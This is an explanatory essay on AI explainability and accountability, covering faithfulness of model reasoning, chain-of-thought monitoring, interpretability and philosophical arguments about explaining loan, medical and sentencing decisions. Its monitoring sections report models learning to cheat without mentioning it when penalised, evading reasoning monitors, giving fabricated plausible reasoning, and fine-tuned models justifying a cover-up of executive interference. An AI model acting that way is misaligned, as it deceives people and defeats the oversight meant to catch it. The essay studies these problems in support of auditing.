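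Before training, the correlations were close to zero. After training on random words, they reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the models made both kinds of error equally often, these correlations would mean that their explanations were right about the inserted word in 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations for hints are higher, at 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper reports exactly the same two figures for a different kind of training, which suggests a copying error, so the random-word results are safer evidence.

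In that other kind of training, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this (0.537 and 0.552 on random words), but when asked to explain their decisions, they often wrote that the word had made no difference. So a model may be able to detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanations.

The skill did not transfer well. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.178 on hints, Qwen showed no transfer from random words to hints, and neither model showed transfer from hints to random words. A bank that trained its model to mention the influence of colleagues' notes could not assume that the model would do the same for postcodes. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives the reader less context.

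Cheah and colleagues point out another problem with how they calculated the reward. They determined which insertions influenced the model's answers before training began and did not update this as the model changed. If the word "secretly" changed the original model's answer but no longer changes the trained model's, the training would still reward an explanation for mentioning it. Some of the measured gain may therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting to match the original measurements, with no improvement in disclosure. They recommend recalculating influence at every training step.

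### How fine-tuning and instructions change the stated reasons

Companies that adapt a language model can also change the reasons it gives, intentionally or not. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied two ways of doing so: fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it).

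The researchers fine-tuned versions of three models with between 9 and 12 billion weights. One version of each learned from people's everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and another from reversed rules that favoured self-interest. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one, the model had to decide whether to reveal that executives had interfered in an investigation. The original LLaMA model chose to reveal it, citing transparency and fairness. The version trained on reversed rules chose to report that the investigation had found no problems, citing the risk to the company's reputation.

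Two of the researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. When the models were given no special instructions, 85% of the reversed LLaMA model's reasons were self-interested, whereas the original model's were mostly about following rules or moral principles. Pixtral shifted in the same direction, with about 65% of its reasons self-interested, although many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen shifted less, and about 70% of its reasons were still moral.

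System prompts had at least as strong an effect. With an instruction favouring honesty and fairness, every sampled reason from all three LLaMA versions was a moral one, including those from the model trained on reversed rules. With the opposite instruction, 85% of the original model's reasons were self-interested. These percentages are imprecise because there were only about 20 sampled reasons for each combination of model and prompt. The fine-tuning often changed the decisions too, so the experiment does not isolate a change in the reasons.

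Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons may not match the model's computation, but they don't think this makes them useless for accountability. They adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's theory that accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum judges the account it receives because it can't observe what went on inside. Nguyen and colleagues propose treating a model's reasons as testimony, which auditors can trace to the training data and instructions that shaped them, while people remain responsible for the system.

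This makes sense for some purposes. If a bank's model writes that it refused someone because people from her neighbourhood are unreliable, a regulator should act on that statement whatever caused the refusal. The statement is evidence of what the bank's system writes to applicants, and perhaps of what the model learned in training. But the regulator can learn much less from an acceptable reason, because a single instruction changed the reasons so completely in this experiment. A bank could instruct its model to explain every refusal by affordability, and a regulator reading the letters would then learn more about the instruction than about the refusals. Courts do judge testimony, but they also compare it with other evidence. Here, that would mean running the model again with changed inputs.

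Some of the false accounts may also be hard to challenge. On a separate set of 1,819 test cases, 63.4% of the reversed LLaMA model's answers were wrong by the original rules but internally consistent, compared with 8.3% for the original model. Nguyen and colleagues observe that readers can at least tell from a vague or contradictory justification that something is wrong.

### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

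Whether it matters that a model's reasoning mentions its use of a hint only a quarter of the time depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs complete reasoning for her own case, while an auditor who wants to know whether the model ever uses postcodes needs only an occasional mention of their use. Suppose postcodes affected 20 refusals, and the model's reasoning mentions their influence in each case with a probability of 25%, independently of the others. The chance that it mentions their influence in none of the 20 cases is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. At a rate of 2%, as in Chen and colleagues' reward experiment, the chance is about 67%. Incomplete reasoning can therefore be very good evidence of a pattern, unless training has taught the model to leave out what the auditor is looking for.

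*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to read a model's written reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes each word, so if a task is hard enough, it has to write down intermediate results and use them as working memory. The early tests used hints such as "the answer is A", which a model can follow without working memory, so they may have underestimated how much visible reasoning reveals on harder tasks. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested this idea by making harmful tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. Models could then hide what they were doing only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

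OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In an earlier OpenAI study of programming tasks (Baker and colleagues, 2025), a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of a model's attempts to cheat, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

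That is one of several ways in which training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists others. A developer may accidentally let the grader see the reasoning, so that the model is also trained to write reasoning that scores well. Even if the grader sees only the answer, rewarding a certain style of answer can change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. The paper adds badly specified rewards, which give credit for something other than what the developer wanted.

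Developers may be able to undo some of this damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of training against a monitor, and the reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. Their method needs no monitor during training, so it does not teach the model to fool one. However, reasoning can make an output easy to predict without giving its cause. Someone who reads "Debts are 60% of income, so refuse" will correctly predict a refusal, even if the model would have ignored the same debts in an applicant from another postcode.

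In the most detailed study of the current trend, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less revealing. The first, solving problems without writing any reasoning down, improved with some design changes and as models got better at predicting text in their first stage of training (measured by perplexity). The second, controlling what the visible reasoning contains, increased with reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so. Still, they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

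The evidence on models' ability to work without written reasoning is fairly consistent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further results in which more of this ability goes with better text prediction. The evidence on models' ability to control their reasoning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and became worse with more training after the first stage, whereas the November study found that some kinds of later training can make them better. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar overall conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adding that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

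A regulator who accepts visible reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, the last of which is that the monitor catches harm. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring broke down. A bank could use these disclosures to see when it should stop relying on a model's reasoning, even if the reasoning of an older version had been informative.

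### Checking explanations against internal activity

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to find out what it computes, which could provide a check on its explanations that does not depend on anything it writes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced how its parts influenced one another, and confirmed important steps by altering activity in the original model. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of parts estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible, but it did not describe the method the researchers had found.

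They also found that when a user suggested an answer to a calculation too hard for the model, the model worked backwards from that answer, choosing an intermediate result that would lead to it. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, so an auditor reading only the text could not have detected this.

These results show that internal evidence can refute an explanation. Confirming one is harder, because the auditor must show that nothing important is missing. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. The readable copy is also an approximation, so it may not be faithful to the model, as with LIME's explanations.

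Researchers can also test whether a model detects its own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it detected an inserted thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some self-reports therefore depend on the model's internal activity, but this rate is too low to justify trusting the reasons given in a refusal letter.

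A probe is a simpler tool, a small program that learns to recognise one property from a model's internal activity. In Bakker and Anwar's 2026 experiments, training for informative reasoning made both probes and monitors that read the text better at predicting unsafe responses. An auditor could train a probe to detect whether a bank's model has inferred an applicant's ethnicity from her file. A positive result would show that the information was present, but not that the model had used it. To find that out, the auditor would have to run a counterfactual test, suppressing the information inside the model to see whether the decision changed.

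These methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity. A bank that rents its model usually lacks that access, so the developer or an auditor with legal powers would have to use the methods instead. For a decision based on about twenty facts, the bank can more easily check an explanation by changing the fact it names and running the model again.

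## Whether every acceptable system must be explainable

The House of Lords committee would bar a system from decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain them. The usual argument for such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone owes that person the means to understand and contest it.
2. Those means include the reasons for the decision.
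3. Only an explainable system can supply the reasons.
4. Therefore an unexplainable system may not make such decisions.

Philosophers have disputed all three premises, and the conclusion fails if any of them is false.

### Informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) gives the fullest defence of the first two premises. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers. The city used the model's scores in deciding whom to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

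The teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in what the rules are (representation), adjust one's behaviour to them (agency), and make decision-makers correct mistakes and unfairness (accountability). A refused loan applicant would use representation to object to a rule about postcodes, agency to improve her next application, and accountability to challenge a misread payslip.

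Vredenburgh thinks the interest is strong enough to create a right to an explanation only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices, and companies that control access to important goods. Even there, explanations must protect the interest better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

Someone might contest a decision using evidence of wrongdoing instead of an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, which might suggest that he didn't need one, but Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Someone who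 learns only that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know what the employer thought the score showed, or that it is a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. To contest its use, she needs to know the employer's reasons for relying on it.

Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules, the main reasons for them, and what generally helps people to satisfy them, rather than give a history of what happened inside the computer. The Australian government, for example, estimated welfare claimants' fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income equally among the fortnights. A seasonal worker who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and might get a demand to repay benefits she had properly claimed. Once claimants knew the method, they could show that it was wrong for them without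 learning how the program had handled their own files.

Vredenburgh is more permissive than the committee about the third premise. She would let an institution decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler, approximately true rules, as long as people can get free expert help. She rules out opaque procedures when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She discusses credit as an entitlement, so this ban could cover a loan refusal.

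The approximate rules are a weak point, because a simplified rule must give a different result from a complex model for some possible applicant. But if the bank publishes the rule, an applicant who meets it and is still refused can demand that the bank either lend to her or justify the exception.

In *No right to an explanation*, however, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation.

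### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Other critics ask why anyone should give up accuracy for an explanation. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, groups them together because they judge a procedure mainly by its outcomes. One of them, the philosopher Alex John London, argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard people want to impose on AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they were still uncertain why it worked.

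London adds that convincing theories have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another case, investigators gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the others. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, careful testing matters more than explanation.

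Suppose 80 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and a readable system finds 60 of them while an opaque one finds 68, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable system misses eight more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models benefit patients enough to make up for the missed cancers.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. That preference alone is a poor reason to miss eight cancers, but it matters more if it affects how well doctors use the system, since they may ignore advice they don't trust.

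The comparison with lithium also shows that a reason need not describe a mechanism. A doctor gives a patient a good reason to take a drug by saying that people with the same condition did better on it in trials. A bank could tell a loan applicant, "Our model predicts repayment better than our staff do." That may justify using the model, but it gives the applicant nothing to contest in her own case. A good record does not show that a particular decision was right. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, illustrates this with a nurse who asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient and is told that the surgeon is the best in the world.

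### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the appeal to reliability into a theory called computational reliabilism. According to this theory, people are justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could therefore be justified in believing a chemotherapy dose calculated by such a program without being able to follow the calculation.

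They look for four signs of reliability:

- developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experiments;
- its results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- similar systems have a good record in use;
- experts in the field endorse it.

The theory's standard is stricter than requiring a high test score. Buijsman's example is a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test and still fail the standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

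Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain the first doesn't solve the problem of trust, because people then have to trust the second program. This is a fair objection to post-hoc methods, but it doesn't apply to a scoring sheet, which needs no second program.

However, they do not think reliability alone justifies *acting* on a result. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the warning and be trying to keep the baby safe. Even with a reliable prediction, someone still has to weigh the risks and defend the choice. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. They also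 stress the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

### The comparison with human deciders

Another objection is that people cannot explain their decisions properly either. Durán and Jongsma say that Zerilli and colleagues (2019) reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) also remarks that people's ability to explain themselves is not very impressive. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs support this. For example, a loan officer might sincerely blame an applicant's debts when he was actually put off by her accent.

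Machines are easier to examine than people in one respect. A bank can rerun its model with one fact about an applicant changed and see whether the decision changes. It cannot repeat a loan officer's interview with only the applicant's accent changed, because the officer would remember the first meeting.

Yet an officer's reasons can be useful even if they describe his thinking poorly. Buijsman points out that other people can judge whether the stated reasons support the decision. If the officer says that he refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, his manager can check the applicant's figures and ask why he approved someone at 45% last week. Müller similarly distinguishes a decision's cause from its justification, and says that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want both.

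The scale of automated decisions may also justify holding a machine to a stricter standard than a person. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to his desk, while a faulty model treats every applicant the same way. If several banks rent that model, an applicant may meet the same fault at each of them.

No human decision-maker could give a complete and perfectly faithful explanation, so the comparison with people rules out demanding one from AI systems. But it doesn't excuse a bank from giving reasons that others can check. Institutions already ask their staff for such reasons when the stakes are high, so it is not a double standard to ask for them when the institution uses a machine.

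### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins objects to the rule that every system must be explainable, because he thinks the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a good enough answer. Nobody would require children to be able to explain everything they do, and he argues that the same reasoning applies to AI systems.

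A general rule that AI must be explainable would exclude useful systems whose decisions need no explanation. One program monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to figures Robbins cites, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected cardiac arrests 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins would judge it on its accuracy alone.

Robbins accepts that a loan refusal needs reasons, and concludes that banks should not use machine learning to refuse loans. This limits the committee's rule to certain decisions but makes it stricter there, because Robbins does not think better explanation methods would help. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only if someone can tell which considerations are acceptable, and if people already know that, they can write the decision rules themselves.

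A system can be explainable even if nobody could have written its rules in advance. A bank may know that income and debts are acceptable considerations without knowing how many points each deserves. Machine learning can work out the points from past loans and produce a scoring sheet that anyone can read. People can also recognise a bad consideration when they see it, such as whether an applicant filled in the form in capital letters, even if they would never have thought of forbidding it.

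### What an accuracy figure leaves out

All these appeals to accuracy depend on a system doing as well in use as it did in tests, which it may not. In a well-known medical example, Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that an accurate neural network rated people with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. The records were correct, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

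Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London concludes instead that developers should test a system for the exact decision it will make and use it for nothing else. A trial of the new admission policy would probably have exposed the problem, but possibly only after patients had died. Reading the model could reveal the problem beforehand, at least to a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Explanation and testing can therefore partly replace each other, and explanation is most valuable where a failed test would do serious harm.

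Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, as the critics hold, the accuracy that counts is that of the final decisions, which in serious matters people usually make with the system's advice. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Following it in a random 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy to about 64%, so either they chose very badly when to follow it or the figures are not directly comparable.

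An experiment with 181 professional recruiters is more persuasive. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate assessed job candidates less well than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each candidate, apparently because they trusted the better system and stopped paying attention. Emergency operators could likewise perform worse if they listen less carefully because a program is also analyzing the call. Robbins acknowledges this worry in a footnote.

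It is less clear that explanations would solve this problem. Buijsman concedes that showing people feature attributions or counterfactuals has done little to improve their decisions, but adds that people in these studies often became no better at predicting what the system would do. On this reading, the explanations failed to make the system understandable, so the studies do not show what real understanding would achieve. This defence is reasonable but leaves the benefit largely hypothetical. The best evidence for a benefit comes from a few studies in which people relied less on the system's wrong answers when researchers designed explanations to make checking it easier.

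Buijsman also argues that explanations help developers repair systems. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. The cause of that mistake is easy to guess, but subtler faults are harder to diagnose, and developers who don't know the cause may retrain the system without removing the fault. Similarly, an applicant who accepts all the facts in her file but thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them cannot dispute the bank's reasoning if nobody will show it to her. However, even a fault that developers understand can be hard to fix, because they still have few ways to change one behaviour of a neural network without affecting others.

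These arguments do not establish that every system must be explainable. Buijsman admits that an argument from outcomes cannot count against an opaque system if it leads to better final decisions despite these problems. The proposed solution is to change what the system is used for, so that people can explain the decision even though nobody can explain the system. One health insurer uses AI to approve and pay straightforward claims automatically. Its staff examine the rest without AI, so a person can give reasons for every rejection. Another system suggests tests that would help doctors determine whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctors base their diagnosis on the results.

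If such arrangements work, the third premise is false. The person affected can get reasons from someone other than the system.

### A cancer detector

How much an institution needs an explainable system depends largely on whether it can check the outcomes and whether it owes reasons to the people affected even when the outcome is right. A system that examines moles for cancer is the easiest case. If it flags a mole, a doctor takes a biopsy, which shows whether the system was right. Missed cancers take longer to appear, but follow-up can find many of them. Robbins cites research in which such a system outperformed dermatologists, who also find it hard to say exactly what makes a mole look malignant.

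Good average accuracy is not enough, because the same kind of system can do poorly on dark skin. Testers can find this by comparing error rates across groups of patients, without explaining any single result. Buijsman also describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system assessed each patient separately, instead of the usual two radiologists. A warning from either led to further tests. The arrangement found more cancers with less work, and the radiologist could not lazily copy the system.

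The patient still needs information. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, identify three concerns behind patients' questions:

- **Certainty.** A patient who is about to choose a treatment wants to know how good the evidence is.
- **Surprise.** A patient who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the doctor ruled it out.
- **Suspicion.** A patient may doubt the process itself, for example because the company that made the system has a commercial interest in the result.

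Ploug and Holm argue that current explanation methods do not adequately answer these questions because they mostly describe which features a system uses in general. This is too sweeping, since LIME can explain a single result. But a patient still can't learn from a map of the pixels that influenced the system why she has this disease and not another, how often the system is wrong, or why her doctor believed it. She can learn more about these things from the biopsy and the system's record. If she remains suspicious, she may need a second opinion, which Ploug and Holm say is sometimes necessary to contest a diagnosis.

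A hospital can give a patient good reasons for her treatment without being able to explain the AI system that detected her cancer. If no interpretable system finds as many cancers, the hospital should use the opaque one, provided that it has tested the system on patients like its own and keeps checking the results. This example refutes the claim that every acceptable system must be explainable. The argument for using an opaque system would be much weaker if the system also chose the treatment and no later test could reveal a mistake.

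### A loan refusal

A bank can see whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications, approves 7,000, and finds that 95% of those borrowers repay. Its records would be the same whether 500 or 2,000 of the 3,000 people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate the number by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects, but that costs money, and an individual applicant would still learn nothing about her own refusal.

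A loan applicant who is refused is also owed reasons, however accurate the system is. Even if 60% of people with files like hers default, she may be one of the other 40%, and the bank may have misread her income. Vredenburgh argues that she needs to know the rule to correct such a mistake or qualify next time. European and American law both entitle her to some account of the refusal.

A scoring sheet meets this need directly, and Rudin's evidence suggests that a bank often loses little accuracy by using one. If the opaque model is more accurate, requiring the sheet leads to more wrong decisions, including refusals of good borrowers. Like the health insurer, the bank could reduce this harm by letting the opaque model approve loans and having an officer decide the remaining applications by published rules, without seeing the model's score.

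One weakness of this design is that the officer knows the model did not approve these applicants and may be harsher on them as a result. If the model approves people from one neighbourhood too readily, everyone else faces a stricter test, and the officer will not mention the model's bias when honestly explaining a refusal. The bank would therefore also have to compare its automatic approvals across groups. But the applicant would have a rule she could read and a person who had to defend the refusal.

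### A criminal sentence

A court that uses a system to predict reoffending also cannot fully check the predictions. It can observe whether people it releases commit new crimes, but not whether those it imprisons would have. More fundamentally, a sentence also depends on what the offender did and what punishment that deserves, and no later event shows whether the court got this right.

Reasons matter here even when the prediction is correct. Robbins imagines a police officer who tells a judge that an offender is high-risk. The judge may accept this if the officer's reason is that the offender threatened further violence while in custody, but should reject it if the reason is the colour of her skin, even if she turns out to be dangerous. A court that sees only an accurate score cannot tell these cases apart. Vredenburgh adds that punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid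 it by obeying rules they could know, and a defendant who does not know why a sentence was increased has little basis for an appeal.

A critic might reply that judges also hide prejudices behind respectable reasons, and that an opaque system could produce more consistent sentences and less crime. If the evidence were good enough, someone who cares only about those results would have to accept the system, but someone who thinks the state owes prisoners an explanation of why it is locking them up would not, however accurate the system became. More testing will not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the state owes people.

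Changing what the system is used for helps less in sentencing than in lending. A judge who sees a risk score can always write reasons that do not mention it, so the defendant could not tell whether it had added two years to the sentence. The three-rule list that Rudin describes is readable and predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. If a future opaque system predicted better than any readable one, a court could use it to decide who gets help with housing or addiction after release, but it should not show the score to the sentencing judge.

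## Why an explanation alone cannot show that a system is acceptable

A bank could give every refused applicant a true explanation that she can understand and still have an unacceptable system. Few people claim outright that explanation is sufficient, but Górski complains that companies often rely on explanation methods alone to claim that they comply with the law. Three separate objections to treating explanation as sufficient hold even if the bank is completely honest.

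### A true explanation of a bad system

A lender could publish a scoring sheet that takes 100 points from anyone living in certain postcodes. The sheet would completely explain every applicant's score, and applicants could recalculate their own. But if most people in those postcodes belong to one ethnic group, the lender may still be discriminating unlawfully.

Newman, writing for Brookings, describes how students in England received exam grades in 2020 from a simple algorithm that favoured rich schools by giving weight to each school's past results. Students protested in cities around the country. They objected to the algorithm because they knew how it worked, so the explanation was useful in giving them grounds to reject the system.

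A fault can also lie in what the developers chose to predict. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a health system used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. A patient who had received little care could have low predicted costs however ill she was. An attribution could accurately list the facts that lowered her prediction without revealing that cost was the wrong thing to predict. A bank might likewise train its model to predict the profit from each borrower instead of the chance of repayment, and every explanation of the resulting scores could still be true.

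### What single refusals leave out

Explanations of single decisions also do not show how a bank treats people in general. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. The bank refuses anyone who has missed payments or has a credit history shorter than three years. Group B includes many recent immigrants, who have short histories but repay as reliably as established borrowers.

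| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for missed payments (30% would default) | 100 | 100 |
| Refused for a short credit history (5% would default) | 100 | 300 |
| Approved (5% will default) | 800 | 600 |
| Share refused | 20% | 40% |
| Defaults if the bank lent to everyone | 75 | 75 |

The groups are equally risky, yet the bank refuses group B twice as often. All 600 refusal letters give a true reason that most loan officers would accept. "Your credit history is short" sounds sensible, although in this example a short history is unrelated to repayment.

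Someone who collected all 600 letters would still need to know which group each person belonged to and how many people the bank had approved to calculate either refusal rate. Publishing the bank's whole rule would not be enough either, because the disparity also depends on how many people in each group have short histories and how well they repay.

An auditor could find the disparity quickly by comparing decisions. In 100 applications from each group, she would expect about 20 refusals in group A and 40 in group B. If the bank refused both groups at the same rate, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in 500 audits. Showing that the groups are equally risky would be harder, because the bank would have to lend to some people it normally refuses.

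Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that some kinds of discrimination may be visible only in aggregate. They report that in some areas of American law, including employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. The explanation then has to account for the statistics. A bank that produced 400 sensible letters to group B would not have accounted for the difference between 20% and 40%.

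Refusal letters are equally poor evidence of how often a system makes mistakes, because they leave out approved borrowers who later default. Developers normally estimate a model's error rate from cases it did not see in training. Huang and Grote explain that this estimate is reliable only if future applicants resemble those cases. Some researchers they cite consider explanations a useful sanity check but recommend more efficient precautions against such failures, for example detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data.

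### Whether the decision was right

An accurate account of how a decision was made does not show that the decision was right. Górski develops this point with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which covers how someone arrived at a result, and the *context of justification*, which covers the reasons that support it. A judge has to state the facts and the law and show how her decision follows from them, but she does not have to report which neurons fired while she considered the case. If she relies on an expert witness, she cannot justify her ruling just by reporting that the expert reached the same conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

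Most technical explanations belong to the context of discovery. In research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret them, because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a bank can formally comply with the law by supplying them, yet give consumers nothing they can use.

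An applicant might learn from SHAP that her debts lowered her score by 0.09. A justification might read: "Your debt payments take up 52% of your income. We lend only up to 40%, because borrowers above that limit default much more often." She can check the 52%, ask for the evidence behind the 40%, and argue that her case is an exception. Górski also cites European guidelines under which companies should explain what kinds of data they use and why those data are relevant.

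Górski describes a justification as external and persuasive, which makes it easy to abuse. A bank whose model refused an applicant because of her neighbourhood could still send her a justification that cites her debts. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of expert rules to guard against errors. This would make justifications easier to produce, but would not by itself ensure that they state the real cause of a refusal.

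The bank should therefore tell the applicant both what actually led to the refusal, as the CJEU requires, and why that was a good reason. An auditor can test the justification by checking whether the bank applies its 40% limit to everyone.

Huang and Grote use "justification" for the broader question of whether anyone should use the model at all. They argue that developers and the institutions using a model must answer this question with evidence of reliability and fairness that ordinary applicants lack the expertise to assess. A bank could justify using its model well and still be wrong about a particular applicant.

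### What can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what a loan applicant would need in order to show that a bank was wrong about her by the bank's own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with file x will repay, and τ the lowest probability the bank accepts. The bank doesn't know p and can't be certain of x, so it relies on a model's estimate, p̂, and a recorded file, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

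$$\text{Correct decision: lend if } p(x) > \tau \qquad\quad \text{Actual decision: lend if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

An applicant has good grounds to contest a loan refusal if the correct decision was to lend. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods, even combined with sound common sense, cannot establish that lending was correct.

Suppose the bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she earned £30,100. She may reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval at £30,100. Most models make some errors, so an error in one of two similar cases is weak evidence against either decision. The paper reaches similar conclusions about LIME and Anchors.

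The paper recommends other evidence. One kind comes from training many models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers. Suppose 60 of 100 equally good models refuse the applicant and 40 approve her. At least 40 of them must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as grounds for contesting the decision. It is a reason for a person to review her case, but it does not show that the 60 are wrong. Agreement among all 100 models would not prove them right either, since they learned from the same data.

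An applicant has a stronger argument against a refusal when the bank relied on incorrect facts. Suppose the bank recorded her income as £30,000 when she earns £46,000, and its model would approve her on £46,000. The bank then cannot defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The explanation "on £45,000 we would have lent" would help her, but only because it happens to mention the fact the bank got wrong. To find other mistakes, she needs to see her file and try corrected versions of it on the model.

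She might also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using extra evidence does not increase the number of mistakes an ideal decision rule makes on average. But the bank's model has no input for the contract, so she and the bank would have to argue about how much difference the contract makes.

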